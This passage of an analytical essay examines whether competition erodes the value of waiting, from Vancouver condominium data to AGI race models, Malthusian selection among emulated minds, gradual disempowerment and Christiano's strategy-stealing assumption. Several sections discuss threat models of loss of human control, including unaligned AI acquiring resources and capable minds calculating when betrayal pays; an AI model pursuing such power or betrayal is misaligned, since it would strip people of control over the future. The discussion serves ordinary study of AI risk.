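Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, tested whether rivals weaken the case for waiting, using data on 1,214 condominium developments built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. Grenadier's work had implied that competition would erode the value of waiting, but Robert Novy-Marx had argued in 2005 that this value would survive in property markets because no two sites are perfect substitutes.

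Bulan and colleagues estimated how a project's chance of going ahead changed with the volatility of condominium prices in its neighbourhood. They separated price swings that followed the wider market from those that did not. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility unrelated to the market lowered the chance of development by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in real prices would have. The same increase in market volatility had about the same effect as a 7% fall in real prices.

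The more potential competitors a project had nearby, the less volatility delayed it. For the 5% of units with the most competitors, volatility unrelated to the wider market had virtually no effect on timing. Apart from weakening the effect of volatility, the number of competitors made little difference. Dislike of risk alone would also have led developers to build less when prices were volatile, but it is hard to see why it would make that effect depend on nearby rivals.

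The study measured when developers built, not whether they would have done better to wait. Neighbourhoods with many competitors may also have differed in other ways. Rivals apparently weakened the motive for delay even though a developer whose rival built first kept its own site and could build later.

### A catastrophe that drops out of the calculation

Preemption in property costs the builders money, but some researchers fear that in AI, whoever goes first could cause a disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model in which teams give up safety to gain speed. The risk of disaster in the model can rise with the number of teams, their enmity and, more surprisingly, how much they know about one another's capabilities.

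Later models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. One might expect a large enough danger to slow such a race down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. His model has two players. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower, and their expected payoffs are:

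L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a safe AGI and I is the cost of the investment. The probability that the system is safe is π, which rises with time spent on safety research. If the system is unsafe, each player suffers damage D. S is the follower's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because an unsafe AGI harms both players, whoever deployed it. It therefore disappears when a player asks whether leading is better than following. Setting L equal to F gives the value at which it becomes worthwhile to get in first:

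V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D is absent from this threshold. It does appear in the value at which the leader breaks even after counting its own expected damage:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

If the value of AGI lies between V_P and V_S, each player would rather deploy it than let the other do so, even though deploying has a negative expected payoff. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Greater damage widens the region because it raises V_S without changing V_P. If the investment is 100, the chance of safety is 80% and the follower receives nothing, the thresholds are as follows.

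| Damage to each player, D | Preemption threshold, V_P | Break-even threshold, V_S | Threshold counting both players' damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 375 | 625 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 2,625 | 5,125 |

The last column gives the value at which a planner who cared about both players would deploy. This value is higher than V_S because even a leader that counts its own losses ignores the follower's.

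The result gets worse if each player thinks it would be the more careful one. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the damage D multiplied by the difference between the players' chances of safety. If a player puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75%, damage of 1,000 lowers V_P from 125 to 62.5. Damage of 2,000 lowers it to zero, so the player would deploy an AGI of no value to keep the other from going first. Both players can reason this way, although at most one can be right about being safer.

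Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would do little to slow the race. It might raise each player's estimate of D, but D can affect V_P only through the saviour premium, and then only by lowering it. He thinks such an accident would matter only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

### What if both players hold back?

All of this depends on comparing leading with following. Suppose AGI is worth 200 and D is 1,000, which puts the players in the suicide region. Leading is worth −140 and following −200, but both players would do better if neither deployed, because each would get 0.

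*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, models two countries that each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

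Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before accounting for the danger. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the gain is 16.

| Shared cost, c | The other country's pace | Payoff from baseline | Payoff from accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 66 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 34 | 50 |
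| 20 | Baseline | 60 | 56 |
| 20 | Accelerated | 24 | 40 |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. When c is 20, a country does best to do whatever it expects its rival to do. If it expects acceleration, it gains 16 by accelerating too. That gain is the same at either value of c because both countries bear the danger once the rival has accelerated, so it cancels out, as it does for Tan. Abraham and colleagues therefore find that mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the shared danger.

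*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise argues that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, in which a state does better to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by Root, another RAND author, suggests that risks that accumulate as AGI is developed could create conditions for cooperation.

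Tan's payoffs produce the same kind of game if the players choose only once. Suppose AGI is worth 200, D is 1,000, and each player is equally likely to lead if both deploy. Each then expects −170 when both deploy, and a player does better to hold back if they think the chance that the rival will hold back too is more than about 18%. If D is 10,000, the required chance falls to 1.5%. The advantage of leading over following is 60 in both cases, but a player who breaks mutual restraint loses far more when D is larger. Under these conditions, a warning shot could help. It would help less if each player distrusted the other's safety work, because the advantage of leading would then also grow with D.

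But Tan's players can deploy at any time instead of choosing only once, and safety improves while they wait. With the same values, deploying becomes profitable for the leader once the chance of safety passes about 92%. If both waited until it reached 99%, the leader would expect 88 and the follower −10. Each would want to deploy slightly before the other, and the date would move earlier, as it did with the product launch, until the chance of safety was only 50%. At that point, leading and following are equally bad, at −500 each.

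So a promise to wait until AGI is safe would not be enough to support restraint here. The players would also have to agree on what happens afterwards, because expecting a contest over a safe AGI gives each a reason to deploy an unsafe one. Tan leaves calculating the value of continued waiting for later research, but the example suggests that including it would not make waiting rational if the first to deploy still took everything.

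Abraham and colleagues get a more hopeful result partly because a country in their model cannot wait for years and then accelerate at the end. Acceleration also gives a much smaller advantage. In their illustration, it raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, whereas the first player to deploy in Tan's model is certain to lead. The firms in Weeds's model could likewise wait together only when starting early gave a small enough advantage. When Abraham and colleagues let countries choose repeatedly, restraint becomes easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

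### Changing the payoffs

One of Tan's two main remedies is to make the leader liable for unsafe deployment. This liability falls only on the leader, so it does not cancel and V_P rises. With D at 1,000, a liability of 1,000 raises V_P to 375, which eliminates the suicide region. A liability of 2,000 raises it to 625, the threshold for a planner who counts both players' damage. Tan recommends the larger amount, which is twice the damage to each player.

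A company cannot pay damages after a catastrophe that destroys it or the courts. Tan therefore proposes that developers post collateral in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without independent safety certification. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. The proposal makes more sense for disasters that people would survive, and he notes that even a smaller deposit would raise the threshold somewhat.

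This proposal does not match Tan's equation. In the equation, the leader pays only if its system proves unsafe, but under the proposal a developer would lose its collateral after any uncertified deployment. A certain loss deters more than a possible loss of the same size, so with an 80% chance of safety, certain forfeiture of 400 would raise V_P as much as a liability of 2,000 that applies only to unsafe systems. The deposit could therefore be much smaller than Tan's rule implies, though still enormous if D is the cost of global ruin.

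His other remedy is to share the prize. A windfall clause, for example, would commit the winner to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. The follower's share that brings V_P up to the planner's threshold is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

This is 40% when D is 1,000 and about 49% when D is 10,000. It never exceeds half, because a follower that gets half the prize and bears none of the cost has no reason to lead.

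Sharing seems the more fundamental remedy because it removes the reason for the last-minute dash. But Tan's equations leave out that an AGI powerful enough to let the winner dominate everyone else would also let it break its promise to share. A rival that foresaw this would treat S as zero regardless of the agreement. Sharing works best when the winner will still need something from the loser, or when enforcement does not depend on the winner's goodwill.

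### How many developers are too many?

Tan expects his result to hold with more than two players, since the shared damage would still cancel between any pair. But the number of players can matter for other reasons. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety.

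If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts effort towards speed, which raises the chance that AGI, if it arrives, will be catastrophic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the market is below a critical size, yet they still race above that size, where achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

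The example at the start of this section also has a critical size, between three and four actors. With four, waiting loses its value, but each actor still expects to gain by building. In the AGI model, by contrast, firms above the critical size would be better off if no firm achieved AGI, which is much the same position as that of players in Tan's suicide region.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, reverses at the critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. Mergers, devices that let firms commit themselves, and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. None of these is a safe general rule, because the right policy depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical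 size, and the model alone does not determine that for the actual industry.

### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

The models' conclusions differ mainly because their assumptions differ about the prize, the loser, how similar the players are, and what each player expects the other to do next.

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything because AGI would give its owner decisive military and economic superiority. This is plausible if an AI system can rapidly improve itself, so that a lead of a few months grows too large for anyone to close. The assumption fits commercial AI poorly, because several companies sell comparable systems at once and rivals may imitate a model or steal its weights. Abraham and colleagues note that much of the benefit may come from adopting AI widely, which a country can do even if it wasn't the first to develop it. They also say that a follower might gain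 from the leader's efforts.

Uncertainty about this assumption doesn't remove the pressure to race. A player who thinks the follower is equally likely to get 40% of the value or none of it will act as if the share were 20%. With an 80% chance of safety, V_P is then 208, far below the 625 that a planner would require when D is 1,000. A moderate chance that the winner takes everything can therefore cause much of the harm that certainty would.

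Katzke and Futerman make a different objection, that a race also raises the risk of war between great powers if AGI would give one state a decisive military advantage and states put survival first. A state that expected to lose might attack before its rival built AGI. The leader's prize would then be much less secure than it looks in Tan's payoffs, where the follower loses without responding.

The loser's payoff may be well below zero. Tan says the follower loses its sovereignty, but when S is zero, his equations give a follower in a world with a safe AGI the same payoff as if nobody had deployed one. If domination were as bad as losing 100, the follower's expected payoff in the earlier example would fall from −200 to −280. Holding back would then require a 33% chance that the rival would hold back too, instead of 18%. Setting the payoff to zero therefore understates the fear of losing that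 Tan considers so important. For a company, however, losing usually means lower profits, and its owners and staff may still benefit from a competitor's safe AGI.

Even without an agreement, governments can reduce the pressure to deploy early. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its long-term options open, however AGI develops. They favour resilience and ways to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons over trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could safely come second would have less reason to deploy early. But the same defences might look threatening to a rival that expected to use similar ones as cover for its own attack, or that suspected the United States of planning to do so.

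Symmetry is most plausible for the worst outcomes. If AGI killed everyone, it would make no difference who had deployed it, so the damage would cancel exactly. After a smaller accident, the company responsible may lose customers, pay damages or face prosecution while its competitors escape. This works like Tan's private liability and raises the threshold for deployment. His argument therefore applies best to extinction and much less well to the accidents developers are more used to handling.

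Developers are also unlikely to agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume a shared assessment, but developers may read the same evidence differently, and those who don't believe in a large shared risk won't hold back because of it. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the least worried actor decides for everybody, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

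Capabilities also differ, which sometimes makes waiting more reasonable. A developer that knows its rivals are years behind can wait without much fear of preemption, and Tan accepts that it could then return to an ordinary weighing of advantages and disadvantages. The developer must be able to see its lead, and the lead must last long enough to be useful. If a rival catches up faster than safety research advances, the developer runs out of time before the careful work is done.

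Tan says he disagrees with Abraham and colleagues because they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each side can assume the other will accelerate. To support his model, he points out that China and the United States sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. That evidence is weak, because both countries would have done the same if their leaders had thought the danger small, or if they were in the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues describe.

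AI developers are competing, but their next moves aren't fixed. Every large training run and every release involves a new decision, and companies have occasionally paused. Tan's assumption becomes reasonable near the end, if one developer is about to deploy AGI and another can only choose whether to deploy first. It is less reasonable for the years before that, when each can still respond to what the other does.

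Whether competitors can respond well depends on what they know about each other. Abraham and colleagues argue that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while everyone is far from AGI, then set off a sprint once it reveals that a rival is close. This fits the earlier finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous. An inspection of a rival's data centre may show both that the rival is holding back, which makes waiting safer, and that it could finish next month, which makes waiting riskier.

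## Does selection remove the wish to preserve options, or does it reward patience?

Even if rivals could trust one another to wait, selection could still favour haste, as in the earlier example of a patient group that a hasty one outgrew. If restrained actors grow at 2% a year and unrestrained ones at 3%, both continuously and from equal numbers, the ratio of restrained to unrestrained actors after t years is

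e^(0.02t) / e^(0.03t) = e^(−0.01t)

After 500 years the ratio is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Only the gap between the two rates matters, so growth of 12% and 13% would give the same result.

Over those 500 years, the restrained group has also become about 22,000 times larger. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a group that loses to competitors can run out of resources and die out, or survive as an ever smaller part of a growing world. He thinks the second outcome would be a disaster too, because the fast growers would take space, matter and sunlight that others would have put to better use. A small share of the world is enough for a group that only wants to leave its own valley uncleared, as long as its neighbours respect its property, but not for a group that wants humanity as a whole to keep its options open.

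Once the total population stops growing, a group whose share shrinks also shrinks in number. A small group that others outgrow by 1% a year then loses about 1% of its members each year, unless it holds resources that others can't take.

The calculation also assumes that nobody changes sides. If 0.5% of unrestrained actors adopted restraint each year, the restrained share would settle at 50%, where conversions offset the faster growth of the unrestrained. At 1% a year, it would eventually approach 100%. Selection on values is therefore weaker where ideas spread easily between groups than where descendants reliably inherit their own group's values.

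### Why income falls to subsistence

Thomas Malthus argued that when workers' income rises, more of their children survive, and the extra labour drives wages back down until families have just enough to replace themselves. This requires a population that can grow faster than its resources, which settling space would not prevent for long. As Bostrom notes, even colonists spreading at the speed of light gain resources only polynomially, while a population can grow exponentially. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of such an expansion, the volume within reach grows eightfold, while a population growing at 1% a year becomes about 22,000 times larger.

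In the Malthusian argument, population growth pushes incomes down to subsistence, which leaves households no surplus for restraint that doesn't pay for itself. Suppose a household earns 100, needs 20 to live on, and gives up 2 by leaving a wood standing, a loss it hardly notices. If everyone's income then falls to 20, the household has 18 left and cannot replace itself, and a family that clears its wood takes its place. Restraint that protects a family's own income may still survive, as when farmers close to starvation set aside seed for next year.

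Incomes rose over the last two centuries while birth rates in rich countries fell, which seems to contradict the prediction that population growth will bring incomes down. Bostrom's explanation is that human desires haven't adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks, and few men do. Human reproduction is also slow enough for the economy to outgrow the population. If technology and social organisation stayed as they are, he expects that genetic or cultural selection would spread a stronger desire for children or an aversion to birth control. He cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average. Even if most people's desires didn't change, a few lineages that had as many children as they could afford, and passed on the habit, would eventually bring incomes down.

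Hanson drew a similar picture in *This Is the Dream Time*, a 2009 blog post he revisits in *Dreamtime Drift*. He thought that our distant ancestors had incomes closer to subsistence than we do and behaved more in ways that helped them survive and multiply, and that our distant descendants would too. Like Assadi, he thought that wealth lets people today keep unhelpful values, and he said the same of false beliefs. In the later essay, he admits he gave little thought to how hard and painful returning to adaptive behaviour might be.

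If Hanson is right, people's present willingness to postpone irreversible steps is poor evidence that their descendants will do the same. However, the argument depends on growth running into limits. In his 2008 chapter on space colonisation, Hanson assumes that our descendants will hit hard limits long before a million years have passed.

### Minds that are cheap to copy

Software could multiply much faster than humans reproduce. An emulation, or "em", is a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one, but Hanson has studied what an economy of ems would look like. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said that factories could make ems as fast as anyone wanted, so their numbers would grow very quickly and wages would fall close to subsistence. He added that most humans in history, and most animals, have lived near subsistence.

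*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a market would bring this about. As long as an em earns more than the rent on its computer, someone can profit by making another copy. The extra copies push wages down and computer rents up until the two are equal. Suppose both reach 5 an hour. A new lineage that is 4% more productive earns 5.20, so it can offer 5.10 for the computers, and the existing ems can no longer afford to run.

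An em that earned 50 an hour while its computer cost 1 an hour could spend part of each day considering whether its work closed off something important. If wages fell to the cost of the computer, it would lose its computer to an em that worked all day. Selection would also act more precisely on ems than on human families, because a copy starts out with exactly the same values as the original.

Bostrom asks what sort of minds would remain after a long period of competition. In a scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploaded people stop maintaining abilities that they can hire. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and finally a module that examines its goals and runs its affairs. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and over time they lose to those who outsource. The result might be a rich and extremely complex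 economy with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

In his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious, but because only dull, repetitive labour is rewarded, they have no time for friendship, art, games or anything else they might enjoy for its own sake.

Both scenarios rest on guesses about efficiency. Bostrom accepts that modules from different minds might work together so badly that a mind of roughly human size remains the best arrangement. Music and humour might also survive as costly signals, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow, but he doubts it because digital minds could reproduce without attracting mates and could hire auditors to verify their qualities more cheaply. Some costly signals are also worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying huge amounts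 of wealth.

Option preservation looks even more vulnerable than leisure in these scenarios. An upload that has handed its decisions to a hired module may have no part left that would want to reconsider them. Communities might also give up what they value before anyone overtakes them, because they expect to lose otherwise. The expectation of selection would then change them much sooner than differences in growth would.

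Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario. He says there is no strong reason to think that competition leads to either one by default, or that it doesn't. He is arguing against the belief that evolution can be trusted because it has gone well so far. He considers that weak evidence, since nobody could be around to notice if it had gone badly. If competition does lead to these scenarios by default, he thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent them.

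### How long does selection have?

The spread of farming shows what selection can do when it has plenty of time. Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people couldn't coordinate across the world, so a band that saw the danger could only refuse to farm.

Farming kept its advantage over foraging for thousands of years. Few modern practices keep an advantage that long, so Assadi thinks fast technological change can prevent one practice from displacing all others (a sweep).

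Suppose that technology changes every 50 years, and that each new technology is equally likely to give restrained or unrestrained actors the 1% advantage in growth. After 500 years, there is about a two-thirds chance that the larger group is less than three times the size of the smaller one. The restrained group falls to 0.7% of the other's size only if all ten technologies favor the unrestrained group, a one-in-1,024 chance.

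This protection is weaker if selection acts on haste itself. A preference for coal power might help a country in one century and hurt it in the next, but a habit of adopting every new technology before anyone has studied it might help each time. Rapid change would then keep favouring the same actors. It would protect restraint only if hasty actors often chose badly, for example because some new technologies harmed their first adopters.

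### Which owners grow rich?

The Malthusian argument shows that people who live by their labour lose their surplus when wages fall to subsistence, but owners still collect rent on land or computers. These owners could have enormous incomes and spend some of them on restraint, so it matters which owners selection favours.

Selection tends to favour patient owners. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year on it, but one spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other spends 4%. After a century, the thrifty owner is about 20 times as rich as the other. In a standard economic model, where every doubling of spending brings the same extra satisfaction, an owner who discounts the future at a rate of ρ a year spends a fraction ρ of its wealth each year. If all owners earn the same return r, each owner's wealth grows at r − ρ, and the owner with the lowest ρ eventually holds nearly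 all the wealth.

Economists have studied this kind of selection in more detail. Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) deals with traders whose investments depend on chance. Suppose one asset pays only in wet years and another only in dry years, and 60% of years are wet. Each trader always reinvests a fraction δ of its wealth, and puts a share a of that money into the wet-year asset. The trader's long-run success relative to others depends on

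ln δ − [0.6 ln(0.6/a) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − a))]

The part in square brackets is the penalty for a badly chosen portfolio. It is zero if the trader splits its money 60/40, matching the true odds, and positive for any other split.

| Wealth reinvested | Share in wet-year asset | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | −0.020 |
| 99% | 50% | −0.030 |
| 99% | 90% | −0.321 |
| 99% | 100% | Ruin in the first dry year |

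The trader with the highest score ends up with almost all the wealth. Here the trader who spends the most has the highest score, because it judges the odds correctly. The 50/50 trader falls behind by about 1% a year, so after 500 years it has 0.7% of the winner's wealth, the same ratio as in the growth example. Traders who bet heavily on wet years do far worse, even though those bets pay off more often.

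This result is an argument against the view that selection always favours haste. An actor that rushes into a gamble may grow faster for decades and then lose everything, and over a long period such losses affect which actors survive. But the result assumes that the odds never change, that traders can invest in every possible outcome and never change their rules, and that nobody steals or breaks a contract.

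Saving also has a limit when resources are scarce. Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) examines selection under such conditions. As an illustration, suppose that k units of ditches and tools on a plot of land produce 20√k rations of food a year, and that keeping them in repair uses up k rations. A lineage with 64 units can feed 96 people, one with 100 units can feed 100, and one that keeps saving until it has 144 units can again feed only 96. If selection goes by numbers of people, it favours the lineage that stops at 100 units, so it rewards patience here only while extra saving can support more descendants.

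### What patient owners are patient about

Saving, which delays consumption, is easy to confuse with preserving options, which delays irreversible steps. An owner who clears an old forest, sells the timber and reinvests all the proceeds is very patient, but can no longer choose what to do with the forest.

Suppose two owners both reinvest everything they earn. One develops all of its land and earns 5% a year. The other leaves a tenth of its land untouched so that later generations can decide how to use it, and earns 4.5%. After 500 years, the second owner has about 8% as much wealth as the first. Selection here favors patience in accumulating wealth, but works against willingness to leave choices open for others.

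The result changes if the owner is likely to need the untouched land for its own use. Desert annuals, plants that live for one season, leave some of their seeds dormant even in a good year. A plant whose seeds all sprouted at once would have more offspring in most years, but one drought could end its line. Selection has favoured this dormancy because the plant's own descendants benefit. By the same reasoning, it can favour an owner that avoids irreversible steps to protect its own growth. Hanson's front-running colonists, who would wait ten thousand years for a return that kept pace with the frontier, are also patient only for the sake of their own growth.

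Options that benefit everyone are a harder case. Bostrom imagines a million people who all want a certain kind of being to exist in the distant future. Each knows that their contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend their money on other things and the beings disappear. This is the commons problem again, and selection makes it worse because the few who contribute grow more slowly than those who don't.

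Secure property would at least let restrained owners keep what they have, but Bostrom doubts that it would stay secure. More productive competitors might seize it in a coup or gradually change the law in their own favour. He doesn't think this would necessarily wipe out less productive groups, because a war for resources probably wouldn't simply set the more productive against the less productive. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, rival coalitions might offer less productive groups lasting protection in return for support. A restrained group could therefore survive through a well-timed bargain, even if it grew too slowly to survive otherwise.

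### Can competition produce values worth having?

Countless plankton in the sea compete for the same scarce light and nutrients, yet they have not become identical. A simple reading of the Malthusian argument would predict that one kind of organism takes over everywhere. But an organism that uses energy to grow quickly has less for defence or storage, so none can be best at everything. Each new species also creates opportunities for others to eat it, infect it or live on its waste.

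A trait can also lose its advantage as it becomes more common, a form of what biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Suppose unrestrained actors grow 1% faster than restrained ones while they are rare, but 1% slower once nearly everyone is unrestrained, because they then spend more effort fighting over the same targets. If the advantage changes steadily in between, the population settles at half restrained and half unrestrained. Restraint survives without anyone protecting it, although it never becomes universal.

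Human kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats may be products of hard competition. People who work together can defeat someone who fights alone, and a group can hold together only if its members notice and punish those who exploit it. Slack does not obviously protect values better than competition does. Where survival is easy, habits can drift in any direction, and people would not have chosen most of those directions.

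Competition rewards cooperation only when the actors have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, can communicate, and remember well how others behaved. An actor much stronger than all the others combined has little reason to consider them. Very capable minds might also work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them, and so have no use for a general rule against it. AI systems that could read one another's internal states might cooperate better than people do, but they wouldn't need trust or honour, which help people cope with not knowing what others will do.

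The restraint that emerges this way protects partners and rivals who can retaliate. People born a thousand years from now cannot return a favour or punish a theft, so this kind of selection does little to support keeping options open for them.

Competition might even preserve self-control while changing its purpose. In a 2010 post collected in *Our Past*, Hanson argues that farming succeeded because religion, honour and fear helped get foragers to do things that felt unnatural. He thinks similar methods could work in future competition. Religious ems, for example, might more readily accept deletion when someone introduced a more efficient version of them, in which case self-sacrifice, a recognisable human virtue, would speed up their replacement.

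### Selection among AI systems

Shulman takes this idea further with what he calls superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Such a group could save an em at its most alert, run a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could test teaching methods on millions of copies and keep only the best results. Shulman thinks these advantages would let superorganisms dominate an unregulated market. A country of superorganisms might start a war that killed 90% of its own population, because it could soon replace the dead.

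Superorganisms could stop their values from drifting by replacing each member, after a short period of work, with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Assadi likewise suggests that AGI systems could preserve complex values indefinitely, since they need not age and people could reset them if their goals changed. This would remove much of the variation that selection depends on. However, a group that fixes its values before it has had time to examine them has taken an irreversible step, perhaps the largest one available.

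Bostrom points out that even without copying errors, if the original population includes a few people who would gladly copy themselves without limit, their descendants would come to dominate. Values may also change as minds learn or add new abilities. Bostrom suggests that an upload could copy itself before a major change and give the copy authority to reverse it. This would preserve the option of going back, but it takes time and computing power. Shulman expects that in a Malthusian market, competition could force uploads to adopt modifications that raise productivity even at some risk of insanity or changed values.

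More recent work looks at the AI systems that companies are building now rather than ems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of the future without any AI system seizing power. Firms, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI can do these things more cheaply, competition favours institutions that depend less on people, and those institutions have less reason to listen to them. Each replacement could look sensible and reversible at the time, even as people lost the ability to reverse the whole process. The paper argues from incentives and does not measure whether this selection is happening.

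The arithmetic of growth rates and saving is sound if its assumptions hold, but the idea that AI systems would own resources, pass on their values and compete at subsistence is conjecture. At present, developers decide which models to train further and customers decide which ones to use, so selection is more like dog breeding than the evolution of wolves. Suppose an AI agent asks its user before permanently deleting files. Customers who find the question annoying give developers a reason to train later models to ask less often, but customers who have recently lost files they needed may pay extra for an agent that asks. People can still make restraint more common as long as they do the selecting.

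## Can careful actors compete now and choose later?

Most of the pessimistic models assume that an actor's values determine how fast it grows. In these models, actors with goals besides growth spend resources on those goals and fall behind. But they could postpone that spending. A group that hasn't decided what it wants from the galaxy could expand exactly as its most aggressive rivals do, and think about its aims once nobody can threaten it. If that works, careful actors would lose very little by having to compete.

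### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's picture of colonists burning the cosmic commons. He imagined two advanced civilisations, close together, that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start spending resources on happy lives.

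The two civilisations could send nearly identical probes. Any self-replicating probe must carry an AI system, astronomical records and designs for factories and engines, which might total many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that an instruction to eventually produce welfare would add perhaps a billionth to that data. Since data storage is only a small part of a probe's mass, he suggested that the instruction might slow colonisation by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would affect their progress far more.

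These figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. If the penalty were a million times larger, the gap would be 10,000 light-years, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy. In an infinite universe, the Locusts would eventually get far enough ahead to enclose their rivals, however small the penalty. Shulman answers that the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, so the race ends before a tiny difference in speed can decide it.

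The instruction doesn't have to specify what the resources are for. Shulman noted that the senders could instead tell the probes to obey later orders sent from behind the frontier. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light-years away takes about ten million years longer than a radio signal. Its makers could spend about that long deciding what to do after launch and still have their orders arrive by the time it landed.

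The Eudaimonians would also burn some resources for speed whenever that increased the total they could eventually use. They would cut back as space filled up and have no reason to burn the last systems they reached. One reader replied that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

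### Why selection might not care about values

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to competition in general in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argued that someone who wants a universe full of happy people would not begin by making people happy while a rival filled the universe with copies of himself. Both would acquire resources and defend them, or the altruist might organise others to stop the rival from expanding. Selection would then give the selfish rival no advantage, but it would favour patience, as it does among owners of wealth. People who cared about the distant future would therefore come to have the most influence.

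Christiano gives two reasons why history doesn't look much like this. First, animals and human organisations seldom work backwards from a distant goal. An organisation that values expansion for its own sake expands readily, while one that needs expansion only as a means struggles to expand without compromising its values. Second, people can't pass on their values accurately. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation that hires new staff drifts back towards the values of the people available for hire. He thinks machines that plan well and copy their goals exactly could remove both obstacles.

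In the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, Wei Dai objected that the argument assumes people will build machines that plan far ahead and keep their values stable before much more evolution takes place, and will manage to give them altruistic values. Christiano thought people would probably handle the transition, but put the probability below 90%. Dai also questioned whether these machines could survive among competitors that plan less far ahead and let their values drift. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. That exception is large, because a careful actor can recover from a rival's faster growth if the rival plans badly, but not from being killed. Dai then explained that the kind of machine with stable values that people could build in time might be too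 inefficient to survive competition from other designs.

### What copying a rival requires

Christiano (2019) named the idea and stated it more exactly in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that actors with good values can copy any rival's method of gaining power and so need not fall behind. Suppose unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If the assumption holds, people can expect to end up with at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future. That influence must also be flexible, so that they can decide later what to do with it.

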